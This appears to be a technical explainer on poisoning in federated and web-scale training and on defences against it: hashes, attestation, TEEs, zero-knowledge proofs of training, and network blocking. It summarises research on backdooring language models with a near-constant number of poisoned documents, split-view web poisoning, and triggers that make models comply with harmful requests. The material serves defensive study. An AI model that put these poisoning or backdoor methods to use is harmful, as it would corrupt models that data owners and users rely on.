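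*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker leaves the labels unchanged but slightly alters the inputs so that the model associates them with a different class. An auditor who compares each picture with its label will find nothing wrong. The scanner's signature helps if the attacker altered the image after capture, because the image will no longer match it.

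### What a hash detects and what it misses

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same string, and changing the file even slightly gives a completely different one. With a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

Suppose an attacker wants to relabel an image of a handwritten 1 as a 7. On Monday the data's owner hashes the label and stores the hash where people who can edit the data cannot change it. SHA-256 turns the character "1" into 64 digits and letters that begin 6b86b273. On Wednesday, just before training, a program hashes the label again and compares the two hashes. If the attacker changed the label to "7" on Tuesday, the new hash begins 7902699b, and the program rejects the example. The check misses a change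 made on Sunday, because the owner would already have hashed a "7" on Monday and the two hashes would match.

| What happened | Monday's hash | Wednesday's hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the label | 6b86b273… | 6b86b273… | Accepted, and true |
| An intruder made it false on Tuesday | 6b86b273… | 7902699b… | Rejected |
| An intruder made it false on Sunday | 7902699b… | 7902699b… | Accepted, though false |
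| It was false on Sunday and a colleague corrected it on Tuesday | 7902699b… | 6b86b273… | Rejected, though now true |

The check compares the label with its earlier version, not with the picture. As the last row shows, it also blocks genuine corrections unless the owner records a new hash, and anyone allowed to record one can also approve a false label.

In practice the owner would hash each image together with its label. A hash of the label alone would reveal the label, because anyone could hash all ten digits and see which one matched. Hashing the list of hashes produces a single fingerprint for the dataset, which a client can send to the server before the first round. This commits the client to one dataset, but proving that it trained on that dataset requires other tools, such as remote attestation.

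### Web data that change after someone has checked them

Hashes are especially useful when one party checks the data and another trains on them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined large public collections of captioned images. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the publishers distribute only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads their own copy of the images. Anyone who buys an expired domain can choose which images its addresses return. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the publisher and the user see different images.

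An attacker could have taken control of 0.01 per cent of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, for 60 dollars. New datasets were vulnerable too. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it was released, 0.1 per cent of them were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than 1,000 dollars in total.

The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, returning an error message in place of each image. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. On their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, and left the captions unchanged. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image as intended in 60 per cent of cases. They looked for signs that anyone had carried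 out such an attack and found none.

The publisher can stop split-view poisoning completely by listing a hash of every image and having the download program discard any image that does not match. However, this check also discards images that have changed for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those had their original hash. A strict check would therefore have discarded 62 per cent of the available images, most of which had presumably just been resized or saved in another format. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes it.

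Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, but nearly all third-party download programs ignored them. After Carlini and colleagues alerted the publishers, six datasets began to include image hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to verify them.

A federated system can depend on this kind of data even if its clients never use the web. For example, if a provider assembles FLTrust's root dataset from web addresses without checking hashes, an outsider could corrupt the data the server uses to evaluate every client.

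A Wikipedia snapshot can contain data that were already false when it was made. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but the site publishes snapshots of all its articles twice a month, and a malicious edit made just before an article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. A hash of the snapshot would only confirm that users had received the vandalised version. The site copies articles in a fixed order, and researchers could predict when it would copy most of them to within about half an hour. Ignoring obstacles such as blocked accounts and limits on editing speed, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles.

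For Wikipedia snapshots, changing the timing helps more than a hash. Editors take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism. If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, about 90 per cent of them would be safe from an edit made at a random time. This assumes that the attacker does not use Sybil accounts to restore each edit after editors remove it, so the protection depends partly on controlling who can open an account. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold the snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators. Extending the window for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

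### Why a small percentage can still be too much

Screening often aims to keep bad data below a small share of the total. This makes sense for attacks on overall accuracy, because Shejwalkar and colleagues found that these were nearly harmless when 0.1 per cent of clients had poisoned data. But a backdoor may need only a fixed number of examples, however large the dataset, so even a small share may be enough.

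In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

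| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Chance that a random check of 10,000 documents finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 30% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 1.6% |

A token is a word or a piece of one. The last column assumes that clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A spot check with a fair chance of exposing the attack on the small model would almost certainly miss it on the large one. A rule that tolerated 0.1 per cent of bad text would let about 155,000 poisoned documents into the larger dataset, about 600 times as many as the attacker needs.

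The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, when developers adjust a trained model with a smaller set of examples. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

A screen should therefore have a target for how many poisoned examples get through. Their content also matters. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) suggests that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish, but that most filters would miss documents that plant false beliefs in ordinary prose. Poisoning has become more dangerous as models have begun to act on computers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes how poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's commands.

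It is less clear how far the number 250 applies to federated learning. Souly and colleagues trained every model centrally, studied only simple backdoors, and did not test whether these would survive later safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text to learn a backdoor. A hospital that takes part in every round could contribute many more of these steps to the shared model than a phone that takes part once.

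### Screening on the client's own machine

If the data cannot leave the client, screening has to happen there. Demir, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Attacks and Defenses for Distributed Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, tested client-side screening in a simulated network of 100 vehicles. The vehicles broadcast their position and speed and jointly train a model to recognise malicious messages that flood the network. There is no server, so each vehicle averages its model with its neighbours' models. The attacker relabels malicious messages as benign in some vehicles' training data.

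The defence compresses the 22 features of each message into two numbers and looks for two clusters, one malicious and one benign. It treats a message labelled benign as poisoned if the message lies closer to the centre of the malicious cluster. In the main test, 443 of 1,582 examples were poisoned, and the defender already knew the correct labels. The defence caught 78 per cent of the poisoned examples, or about 346, and missed 97. It also flagged 27 per cent of the benign examples. The paper calls these "false negatives", though most readers would call them false alarms. There could be as many as 308 of them, in which case nearly half of the messages removed were genuine.

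Training on the remaining data still improved the model's detection of malicious messages, by an average of 23 per cent across the settings tested. The screen took less than a second, so its main drawback is that it discards honest data, and clients with rare data would probably lose the most.

If the vehicles had stored hashes of their labelled examples before the attacker arrived, checking the data against those hashes would have found all 443 changes without a false alarm. Screening is more useful when no trustworthy earlier version of the data exists, but then the defender also lacks prior knowledge of the correct labels. Without that knowledge, the screen raised more false alarms to catch the same number of poisoned examples.

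Demir and colleagues used a different screen against backdoors. The trigger was a fixed position written into the message, and the screen removed examples whose position was unusually far from the median. This improved detection of malicious messages by an average of 38.8 per cent. But they applied the screen to the two position features, which carried the trigger. A defender who had to search all 22 features for an unknown trigger would probably do worse.

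Even a good filter may not make an attack much harder. If a text filter caught 78 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through would have to plant about 1,140. That might deter someone who has to break into a hospital to plant each one, but not someone who can post them on a website.

### What the official texts ask for

The guidance from the NSA and its partners is aimed mainly at government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends verifying a dataset before taking it in, signing it on arrival, checking hashes at download, and looking for anomalies before every training run. It advises buyers of data or models to ask suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. It also advises organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data not to use them until there is a way to establish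 trust. The guidance describes filtering at this scale as a "best-effort endeavor".

Two of its recommendations look weak against the attacks that researchers have since described. One is to add clean data until they "outnumber" the poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues published experiments in which much larger amounts of clean data did not stop the backdoor. The other is a rule of thumb that gradual change in the data probably means natural drift, while sudden and dramatic change suggests an attack. If an attacker made small changes in every round, those changes would look like drift.

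The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also revised AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures, in 2025. The document creates no legal duties. It classifies attackers partly by what they control, such as the training data, the labels or the model itself, which helps in judging whether a given safeguard is relevant. For data from the web, it recommends the same check of published hashes as Carlini and colleagues.

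Two articles of the European Union's AI Act create duties for developers of high-risk systems that bear on poisoning. Article 10, on data governance, requires them to manage how they collect, label and clean their data, keep track of its origin, and use datasets that are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning. It also mentions "model poisoning", meaning tampering with pre-trained components. Researchers also use that term for forged client updates, which Article 15 does not name, although its general cybersecurity duty might well cover them.

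Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July. Stand-alone systems, including those that assess credit or job applicants, now have until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the leasing association Leaseurope. A federated credit-risk model would therefore come under the rules eight months before a federated X-ray classifier sold as part of a medical device. The European Parliament also expects the law to take full effect in 2028, according to its timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

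The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Searching for bias differs from searching for poisoned data, but both require examining the data.

### No inspector sees the data

In federated learning, the organiser normally cannot look. The NSA guidance recommends federated learning as a way to protect privacy and, elsewhere, tells developers to verify their training data, without explaining how to do both. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with centralised training, where a single organisation may hold the records of origin, the training logs and the data themselves. When each client keeps its own, it is much harder to establish after an attack who changed what. The controls that a client can apply in full leave the server with little to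 check:

| Control | What an honest client can do | What the server can check without seeing the data |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Prove its identity | The certificate, but not the client's honesty |
| Provenance record | Trace every example to its origin | That nobody has altered the record, if the client shares it |
| Hash of the dataset | Detect any change since the hash | That the client reports the same hash as before |
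| Signatures at source | Reject images its scanners did not sign | Nothing, unless the client supplies a proof |
| Limits on labelling | Enforce them and log each change | Only the client's word |
| Local screening | Remove suspicious examples | Only the client's word |

A dishonest client could invent a dataset, write a plausible history for it, sign the history with its own key, send the server a hash and report that screening found no problems. These records would all be consistent with one another, so the deception becomes difficult only if part of the evidence comes from a source other than the client, such as a scanner with a key issued by its manufacturer.

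Hospitals can also agree to let an outside auditor compare a sample of records with patients' files. This is much better at finding widespread false labels than a small backdoor. If 5 per cent of the labels are false, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99 per cent chance of including at least one. If an attacker has planted 25 backdoored images among 10,000, the chance falls to about 22 per cent, and the auditor would still have to recognise the image. Auditors cannot visit millions of phones, so any check there has to run as software on a device that its owner controls or on data that the phone has sent elsewhere in encrypted form.

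## Can a client prove that it trained as instructed?

A client that can forge an update can usually forge the logs it sends with it. Two techniques give the server better evidence. With remote attestation, hardware in the client's device signs a report on the software that ran there. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, the client shows mathematically that its update follows from a particular dataset, without revealing the data. Both techniques can stop a client from making up an update, but they can't show that its data are true.

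### How remote attestation works

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe the general scheme for remote attestation in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. For example, a server can use it to check whether a hospital's computer is running the official training program. A trusted component on the computer measures the program by computing its hash. The server sends a random number, called a challenge, and the computer's security hardware signs the hash and the challenge together with a private key that never leaves it. The server checks the signature, using a certificate from the manufacturer to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine device. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the hash matches the expected value. In federated learning, the server already has that value because it distributes the program.

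The challenge, a new number that the server chooses and the hardware signs as part of its report, prevents replay. Without it, a computer that an attacker infected in round 12 could resend the clean report it signed in round 11. But the correct number shows only that the hardware signed the report after the server chose that number. The measurement in the report may be much older, and the device's state may change a moment after signing.

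Even with certificates, a federation still needs a list of members. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a company would not want every healthy laptop from one manufacturer on its network. An attacker might also let a clean machine answer for an infected one. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, prevent this by using two keys, one to identify the device and one to sign its reports, with the same serial number in both certificates. Every report can then be traced to one machine, which is fine for the routers they have in mind but less acceptable for people's phones.

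### Measuring software and isolating it

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a chip that stores keys and signs measurements. In the procedure that Fedorkow and colleagues describe, each stage of a computer's start-up measures the next stage before launching it. The firmware measures the loader, the loader measures the core of the operating system, and the operating system can go on to measure the training program. The TPM combines each new measurement $m$ with the contents of a register $r$:

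$$r_{\text{new}}=H(r_{\text{old}}\,\Vert\,m)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function and $\Vert$ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every measurement and their order. The computer also keeps a readable log of the measurements. The server recomputes the register from the log, compares the result with the value that the TPM signed, and looks up each entry in a list of approved software. Malware that replaced the operating system could delete its entry from the log but could not undo that entry's effect on the register, which resets only when the computer restarts and the measurements begin again.

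This procedure relies on the first code that runs, because nothing measures that code. It also checks software only as it loads, not how it behaves later. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal as assuring that the software was "authentic and unmodified when the device started", and they leave continuous monitoring to other researchers.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects code while it runs in an isolated area, or enclave. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that the enclave can produce a report containing a hash of the running code, data from the execution, and a signature made with a key that the manufacturer has endorsed. If a client did all its training in an enclave, the report could cover the update too, and even the client's own operating system could not alter the calculation. But training is hard to fit inside an enclave because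 the TEEs in small devices have limited resources.

A hash of a program also does not reveal an attacker who misuses the program's existing code. For example, a memory bug can let an intruder make a running program jump to the wrong instruction. According to *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (2024), ordinary attestation misses such attacks because the code never changes. Control-flow attestation records the path that a program takes through its instructions. Early versions sent the verifier a single hash of the whole path. *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) notes that reconstructing a long path from such a hash is infeasible, so most recent designs send the full log.

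### Sentinel: recording the training from inside a TEE

*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that applies this idea to federated learning. Sentinel is intended for military devices, such as drones and sensors, that train together where an enemy might break into their software.

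The organiser first instruments the training program by adding code that reports certain events as they happen. The program runs in the ordinary part of the device, and a recorder inside the TEE collects the reports. The recorder logs the program's control flow, including its jumps, calls, returns and branches. It also tracks critical variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset become read-only before training begins. The model's weights, gradients and loss must change during training, so the recorder logs which operations change them.

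At the start of a round, the server sends each client the shared model and a fresh challenge. When the client has finished training, the TEE signs the record:

$$\sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(CF,\;CV,\;\Delta,\;ch)\big)$$

$CF$ is the control-flow log, $CV$ is the record of critical variables, $\Delta$ is the client's update, $ch$ is the challenge and $sk$ is the TEE's private key. The signature covers the update, so a client cannot attach a report of honest training to a forged update. It also covers the challenge, which prevents the client from reusing a report from an earlier round.

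The server checks the signature, then compares the log with the path the program should have taken and stops at the first mismatch. It checks that the settings are correct and stayed fixed, that the gradients came from the step that computes them, and that only the optimiser, which applies the gradients, changed the weights. It averages only the updates that pass. The server does not repeat the arithmetic, which would require the client's data, but relies on the approved instructions having run in the right order.

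In the earlier example with ten clients, an attacker that trained honestly and then overwrote its update with −11 would fail this check, because the number did not come from the optimiser. The two clinics with rare patients would pass, although their updates of 5 look unusual. Robust aggregation rules cannot distinguish a fabricated update from an unusual one produced by training.

### What the tests measured

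Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients that trained image classifiers for 30 rounds on two standard collections, FMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They either shuffled the data evenly across clients or gave each client only half of the classes. Two of the four attacks they tried diverted the program to a malicious optimiser, one to plant a backdoor and the other to lower accuracy. The other two had the same aims but replaced the finished update without changing the program's path.

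With Sentinel, the backdoors never worked. Depending on the data and the attack, they worked on 8 to 71 per cent of inputs containing the trigger with plain averaging, 0.1 to 50 per cent with FLTrust and 98 to 100 per cent with Krum. Sentinel's result is limited evidence of security, because all the attackers broke rules that the recorder enforces and none attacked the recorder itself.

The results for attacks on overall accuracy are less clear. Zhang and colleagues say Sentinel had the highest accuracy, but in their figures it did so in only five of eight tests. In the other three, all on CIFAR-10, the median did better by 0.5 to 1.6 points. Krum's reported accuracy was higher still in two of them, at 88.5 and 84 per cent, but these figures are presumably errors, since no other defence exceeded 69 per cent on those images.

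The researchers measured the cost on Raspberry Pi 5 boards, which are small, cheap computers. These are the averages of 64 runs, each a single pass over 256 examples:

| Model and data | Time without Sentinel | Time with Sentinel | Increase | Size of the record | Server's checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3, CIFAR-10 | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 20.0% | 119 KB | 6.2 ms |
| Small image network, CIFAR-10 | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 17.6% | 16 KB | 2.7 ms |
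| Text classifier, film reviews | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 9.2% | 10 KB | 2.1 ms |

Across all settings, training took 9 to 20 per cent longer and used less than 1 per cent more memory. The size of the record may become a problem with more data, because it doubled whenever the number of examples doubled. At that rate, five passes over 10,000 examples with MobileNetV3 would produce about 23 MB per client in every round.

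The choice of board also limits what the tests can show. A TEE on such a board depends on low-level software, and Trusted Firmware-A's *Raspberry Pi 5*, the documentation for an open-source version of that software, warns that this version "isn't secure". The board seems to have no hardware that can keep ordinary software out of the TEE's memory, so an intruder who controlled the operating system might be able to alter the recorder or copy its key. The measurements give a fair idea of the overhead of recording, but they are not evidence that the recorder would withstand an attack on this board.

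### When the attacker owns the device

Sentinel's guarantee depends on the TEE, the hardware beneath it, the recorder, the instrumentation and the privileged software that controls access to memory. Trusting that software is a large assumption because on most devices it is part of the operating system, so the design seems to offer little protection against an intruder who has completely taken over the operating system.

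Zhang and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tampering with a sensor or causing faults in a chip, though they suggest that unusual execution patterns might expose some of them. This exclusion is reasonable if the attacker is remote, but a dishonest participant has physical access to the device.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can attack its TEE with less than 1,000 dollars' worth of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about 170,000 dollars. They extracted a key that Intel's attestation system relies on from an up-to-date machine with Intel's highest trust status, and could then sign false reports for programs that ran outside any TEE. They also extracted secret keys from a protected program on a recent AMD processor. Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they expect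 data centre operators to guard their machines, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot fix current processors.

These are server processors, and the attack does not carry over directly to the Arm chips in phones and small boards. It is most relevant to a federation of organisations that train on their own servers. Chuang and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to accept only specific processors in places known to be secure. A hospital could meet this condition by renting machines from a cloud provider that the other members trust, but it would then have to move its patients' data to that provider.

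### Why false data pass the check

Sentinel, which Zhang and colleagues present as a defence against both data and model poisoning, stops one form of data poisoning. If an intruder changes a label after the program has loaded the dataset, the recorder detects a write to memory that should be read-only. But if the label was changed in the hospital's archive before loading, the program trains on the false label as instructed and produces a valid report. Signing images at the scanner would expose some changes to the archive, but false data can also carry a genuine signature, for example when a camera is pointed at a staged scene.

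None of the four attacks tested this weakness. Two of them were model poisoning attacks, because the variable they changed was the update. Zhang and colleagues call these two "data-only" attacks in the computer security sense, meaning that they change a program's variables without changing its control flow.

A server that accepts only attested updates limits the attacker to choosing bad data. But Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that an attacker who can invent whole datasets may lose little power.

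The read-only rule also does not prevent a client from loading different data in the next round. To detect this, the recorder could hash the dataset when the program loads it, and the server could compare the result with a hash the client sent before the first round. An attacker could then no longer adapt its poisoned data as training proceeds.

### Proving the calculation instead of trusting the device

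A zero-knowledge proof of training does not depend on special hardware. The client first commits to its dataset $D$ by publishing a value $c$ that conceals the data but prevents the client from changing them later. When it sends an update $\Delta$, it proves that it knows a dataset $D$ that matches $c$ and satisfies

$$\Delta=\mathrm{Train}(w_t,D)-w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the shared model at the start of the round. Proof systems do this by turning the arithmetic of training into equations. The client commits to all the intermediate results, and the server tests the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. The server would need to fix these in advance, or a client could try many and send the most harmful result.

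*ZKBoost* (2026) defines what a proof of training guarantees for models built from decision trees. An honest client can always produce a valid proof. Anyone who produces one must know a dataset that leads to the model, but the data need not be true. The proof reveals nothing about the data or the model beyond the commitments.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, presented a system called Kaizen and tested it on an image network with 10 million parameters. Proving one training step on 16 examples took 22 minutes. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, give a later figure of 882 seconds (just under 15 minutes). Kaizen's proof takes up 1.63 MB and the server can check it in 0.13 seconds, however many training steps it covers.

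Sentinel's simulated clients trained for five passes over their data in each round. For a client with 500 examples in batches of 16, that would be 160 steps. At 882 seconds a step, proving one round would take about 39 hours, and proving thirty rounds would take about seven weeks.

Proving times vary widely between systems. *zkDL* (2023) needed less than a second to prove a training step on 64 examples, also for a network with 10 million parameters. The two results are hard to compare because the networks differ and Kaizen does extra work to combine the proofs of all the steps into one short proof.

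For large language models, Liang and colleagues consider that proving the whole training run would take too much computation to be practical. Instead, they prove that a finished model achieves a certain score on texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. They estimate that this proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, based on adding up the times of separately measured operations. The proof does not show how the developer trained the model, and a backdoored model could still achieve the score because it performs normally on ordinary text.

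Proofs can also cover properties of the data. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) rejects a proof if the trainer used an example from outside an approved set, skipped or reordered updates, or changed the settings. If a scanner's manufacturer or a hospital's auditor maintained such a set, a client could prove that all its examples came from it without revealing which ones it used. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which lets auditors later request the result of any calculation on the committed data. A server could use this for the range check on inputs that Boudou and colleagues suggested. These checks would make it harder to invent data but would still depend on whoever approved the examples.

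Another option, which takes less computation, is for an auditor to repeat the training and compare the results. Different processors round numbers differently, so even honest runs can produce different results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) presents a way to control this, and in one comparison training took 11 seconds and the audit 13.5. However, the auditor has to see the data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

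| Method | What it can show | What the server has to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM report | Approved software started | The chip and its maker, the first code to run, and the software's behaviour since start-up | Not comparable, since it does not follow the training |
| Sentinel | The approved training steps ran in order | The TEE and its maker, the recorder, the instrumentation, the software that protects memory, and whoever holds the device | 9–20% more training time |
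| Repeated training | The same data and program give the same update | The auditor, who sees the data | 13.5 s to audit 11 s of training |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The update follows from the committed data | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | From under 1 s to 882 s per step for networks with 10 million parameters |

Zero-knowledge proofs are the best defense against a dishonest participant because they do not rely on anything the participant controls, but at Kaizen's speed they are too slow for routine training. Attestation is practical now and is better suited to an honest hospital that worries about intruders, since the hospital has good reason to guard the machine.

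## What can an attacker do to the messages between clients and server?

Even an honestly computed update must cross a network to reach the server, and the new model must cross it to reach the clients. An attacker on the network can read, alter, replay or block these messages. Standard cryptography protects well against the first three, but it cannot guarantee delivery. An attacker can therefore do a lot of damage without forging anything, by blocking a few well-chosen clients.

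### Reading, altering and replaying

*SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a paper on driver monitoring, distinguishes passive attackers, who store the traffic they intercept, from active ones, who try to replace updates before passing them on. Passive interception mainly threatens privacy, because an update can reveal information about the data used to compute it. It can also help a poisoner, who needs to know the other updates to set the average exactly.

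Most internet services protect their messages with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". When a client connects, the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two sides then agree on new secret keys. The sender encrypts each piece of data and adds an authentication tag, a short value computed from the data, a secret key and the piece's place in the sequence. If anyone alters, repeats or reorders the pieces, the tags no longer match and the receiver rejects the data.

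On most websites, only the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. A federation that admits only certified members needs mutual authentication, in which the client presents one too.

TLS protects one connection at a time, so a regional server that forwards clients' updates to the central server decrypts each one and could change it. A client's digital signature stays with the update, so the central server can use it to detect changes. The signature should also cover the round number. Otherwise, the regional server could resubmit an update from round 3 in round 300, and its signature would still be valid. Early updates tend to be large, so an old one could make a nearly finished model worse.

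| Threat | What stops it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Encryption | See who sends messages, when, and how long they are |
| Altering | Authentication tags, or signatures if updates pass through other servers | Corrupt an update before the client signs it |
| Replaying | Numbered messages within a connection and signed round numbers between connections | Delay a message until its round is over |
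| Blocking | None of these | Block everyone, or only chosen clients |

### Why a secure channel delivers a poisoned update

*Thermo-FL* (2026) distinguishes clients that manipulate their own updates from outsiders who tamper with honest updates in transit. TLS stops only the outsiders. If an outsider in the earlier ten-client example changes an honest update from 1 to −11, the message's authentication tag no longer matches and the server rejects the message.

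Now suppose a certified client writes −11 itself. Its software encrypts the number, computes a correct tag and signs the update with a genuine key. Every check succeeds, and the server receives −11. The signature identifies the sender but does not show whether training produced the number. An intruder who controls an honest hospital's computer can do the same with the hospital's key.

### Blocking the clients that know one class

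Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) say their paper, *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, is the first study of attackers who control part of the network in federated learning. Such an attacker might have compromised a router or be jamming a radio link, and drops the updates of selected clients to make the model fail on one class. One of their examples is a government that wants to censor a minority language in a word-prediction model.

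The study considers three levels of attacker visibility. Without encryption, the attacker reads every update. The researchers do not expect this in practice but use it to measure the greatest possible damage. With encryption, the attacker sees only which clients take part in each round, and at the most restricted level it sees this for only some of the clients. In all three cases, the attacker also has every version of the shared model because it can join the federation as a client.

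The attack works because uneven data can leave a few clients with most of the information about a class. In the text task, 60 clients each held 1,000 encyclopedia articles from DBPedia-14, a 14-category collection. Only 15 clients had any articles from the target category, which made up 60 per cent of their data. The server selected ten clients at random in each of 300 rounds. The other two tasks used handwritten digits spread over 100 clients and pictures of clothing over 60, and again only between 9 and 15 clients held the target class.

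To find these clients, the attacker records who takes part in each round and whether the shared model then gets better or worse at the target class. Clients that are often present when the model improves probably have data from that class. Without encryption, the attacker can test each update separately, and in the text task it found all 15 clients within 20 rounds. With encryption, it found an average of 9 within 20 rounds and 11.75 after 70. In the digit task, it found only 7 of 15 after 70 rounds.

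The table shows final accuracy on one text category when the attacker blocked five clients, with and without five more clients sending poisoned updates. In the last column, secure aggregation also hides individual updates from the server.

| Attack and defence | No encryption | Encryption | Encryption, and the server sees only sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Blocking | 17% | 22% | 32% |
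| Blocking, with useful clients sampled more often | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Blocking and poisoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with norm clipping | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with useful clients sampled more often | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| The same, with both defences | 94% | 95% | 93% |

When the attacker blocked messages, encryption raised accuracy only from 17 to 22 per cent. The attacker sees the same information in the last two columns, so the difference between 22 and 32 per cent is probably due to chance. Each figure is an average of only four runs.

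The choice of clients matters much more than their number. In a shorter test on text, blocking five random clients left accuracy on the target category at 54 per cent, compared with 53 without an attack. Blocking five chosen clients cut it to 6 per cent, even with encryption. The attack is hard to notice because overall accuracy drops much less. In the main test without encryption, accuracy over all 14 categories fell only from 96 to 91 per cent.

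The attack was strongest in the text task. In the clothing task without encryption, blocking five clients lowered accuracy on the three classes tested by 2, 6 and 11 points. The experiments deliberately confined each target class to a few clients, so they do not show how often real data are this concentrated. In one clothing test, an attacker that could observe only 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 44 per cent of its original value.

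The attacker needs clients that take part repeatedly. Each client in the text task was selected about 50 times, but a phone may take part only once. A government that wanted to suppress a regional language could avoid this problem by blocking the whole region. In a federation of hospitals, the attacker would have many rounds to learn from, but staff would probably notice that the same hospital kept failing to respond.

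### Sampling useful clients more often

Severi and colleagues' defence uses the attacker's own method of finding valuable clients. The server keeps some examples of the class it wants to protect and gives each client $k$ a usefulness score:

$$u_k=\frac{1}{|R_k|}\sum_{t\in R_k}\big[\ell^*(w_t)-\ell^*(w_{t+1}^{k})\big]$$

Here $R_k$ is the set of rounds in which the server received the client's update, $w_t$ is the shared model the client started from, $w_{t+1}^k$ is the client's version after training, and $\ell^*$ is the error on the server's examples. A high score means the client's training usually makes the model better at this class. If secure aggregation hides the individual versions, the server uses the new shared model instead and gives every client in the round the same credit.

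The server then doubles the chance of selecting the highest-scoring clients and lowers everyone else's. Suppose the attacker has blocked five of the 15 clients that hold the class, and the server correctly identifies the other ten. Each of these ten has a 1 in 30 chance of filling any given place in a round, up from 1 in 60, while every other client's chance falls to 1 in 75. Together, the ten clients fill an average of 3.3 of the ten places in a round, compared with 2.5 for all 15 before the attack. This probably explains why accuracy reached 96 per cent, compared with 87 per cent without an attack or a defence.

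More frequent sampling barely helped when blocking and poisoning were combined, because the poisoning clients magnified their updates and overwhelmed those from honest clients. Norm clipping removed that advantage, but on its own it could not restore the knowledge lost through blocking. Using both defences brought accuracy to 94 per cent.

Encryption helps this defence much more than it hinders the attack. The attacker can't read the encrypted updates and has to guess from the shared model, while the server can still examine each update. In one digit-recognition test with ten clients blocked and ten poisoning, the combined defence reached 51 per cent accuracy on the target class without encryption and 94 per cent with it. Accuracy was 84 per cent when the server could see only sums of updates.

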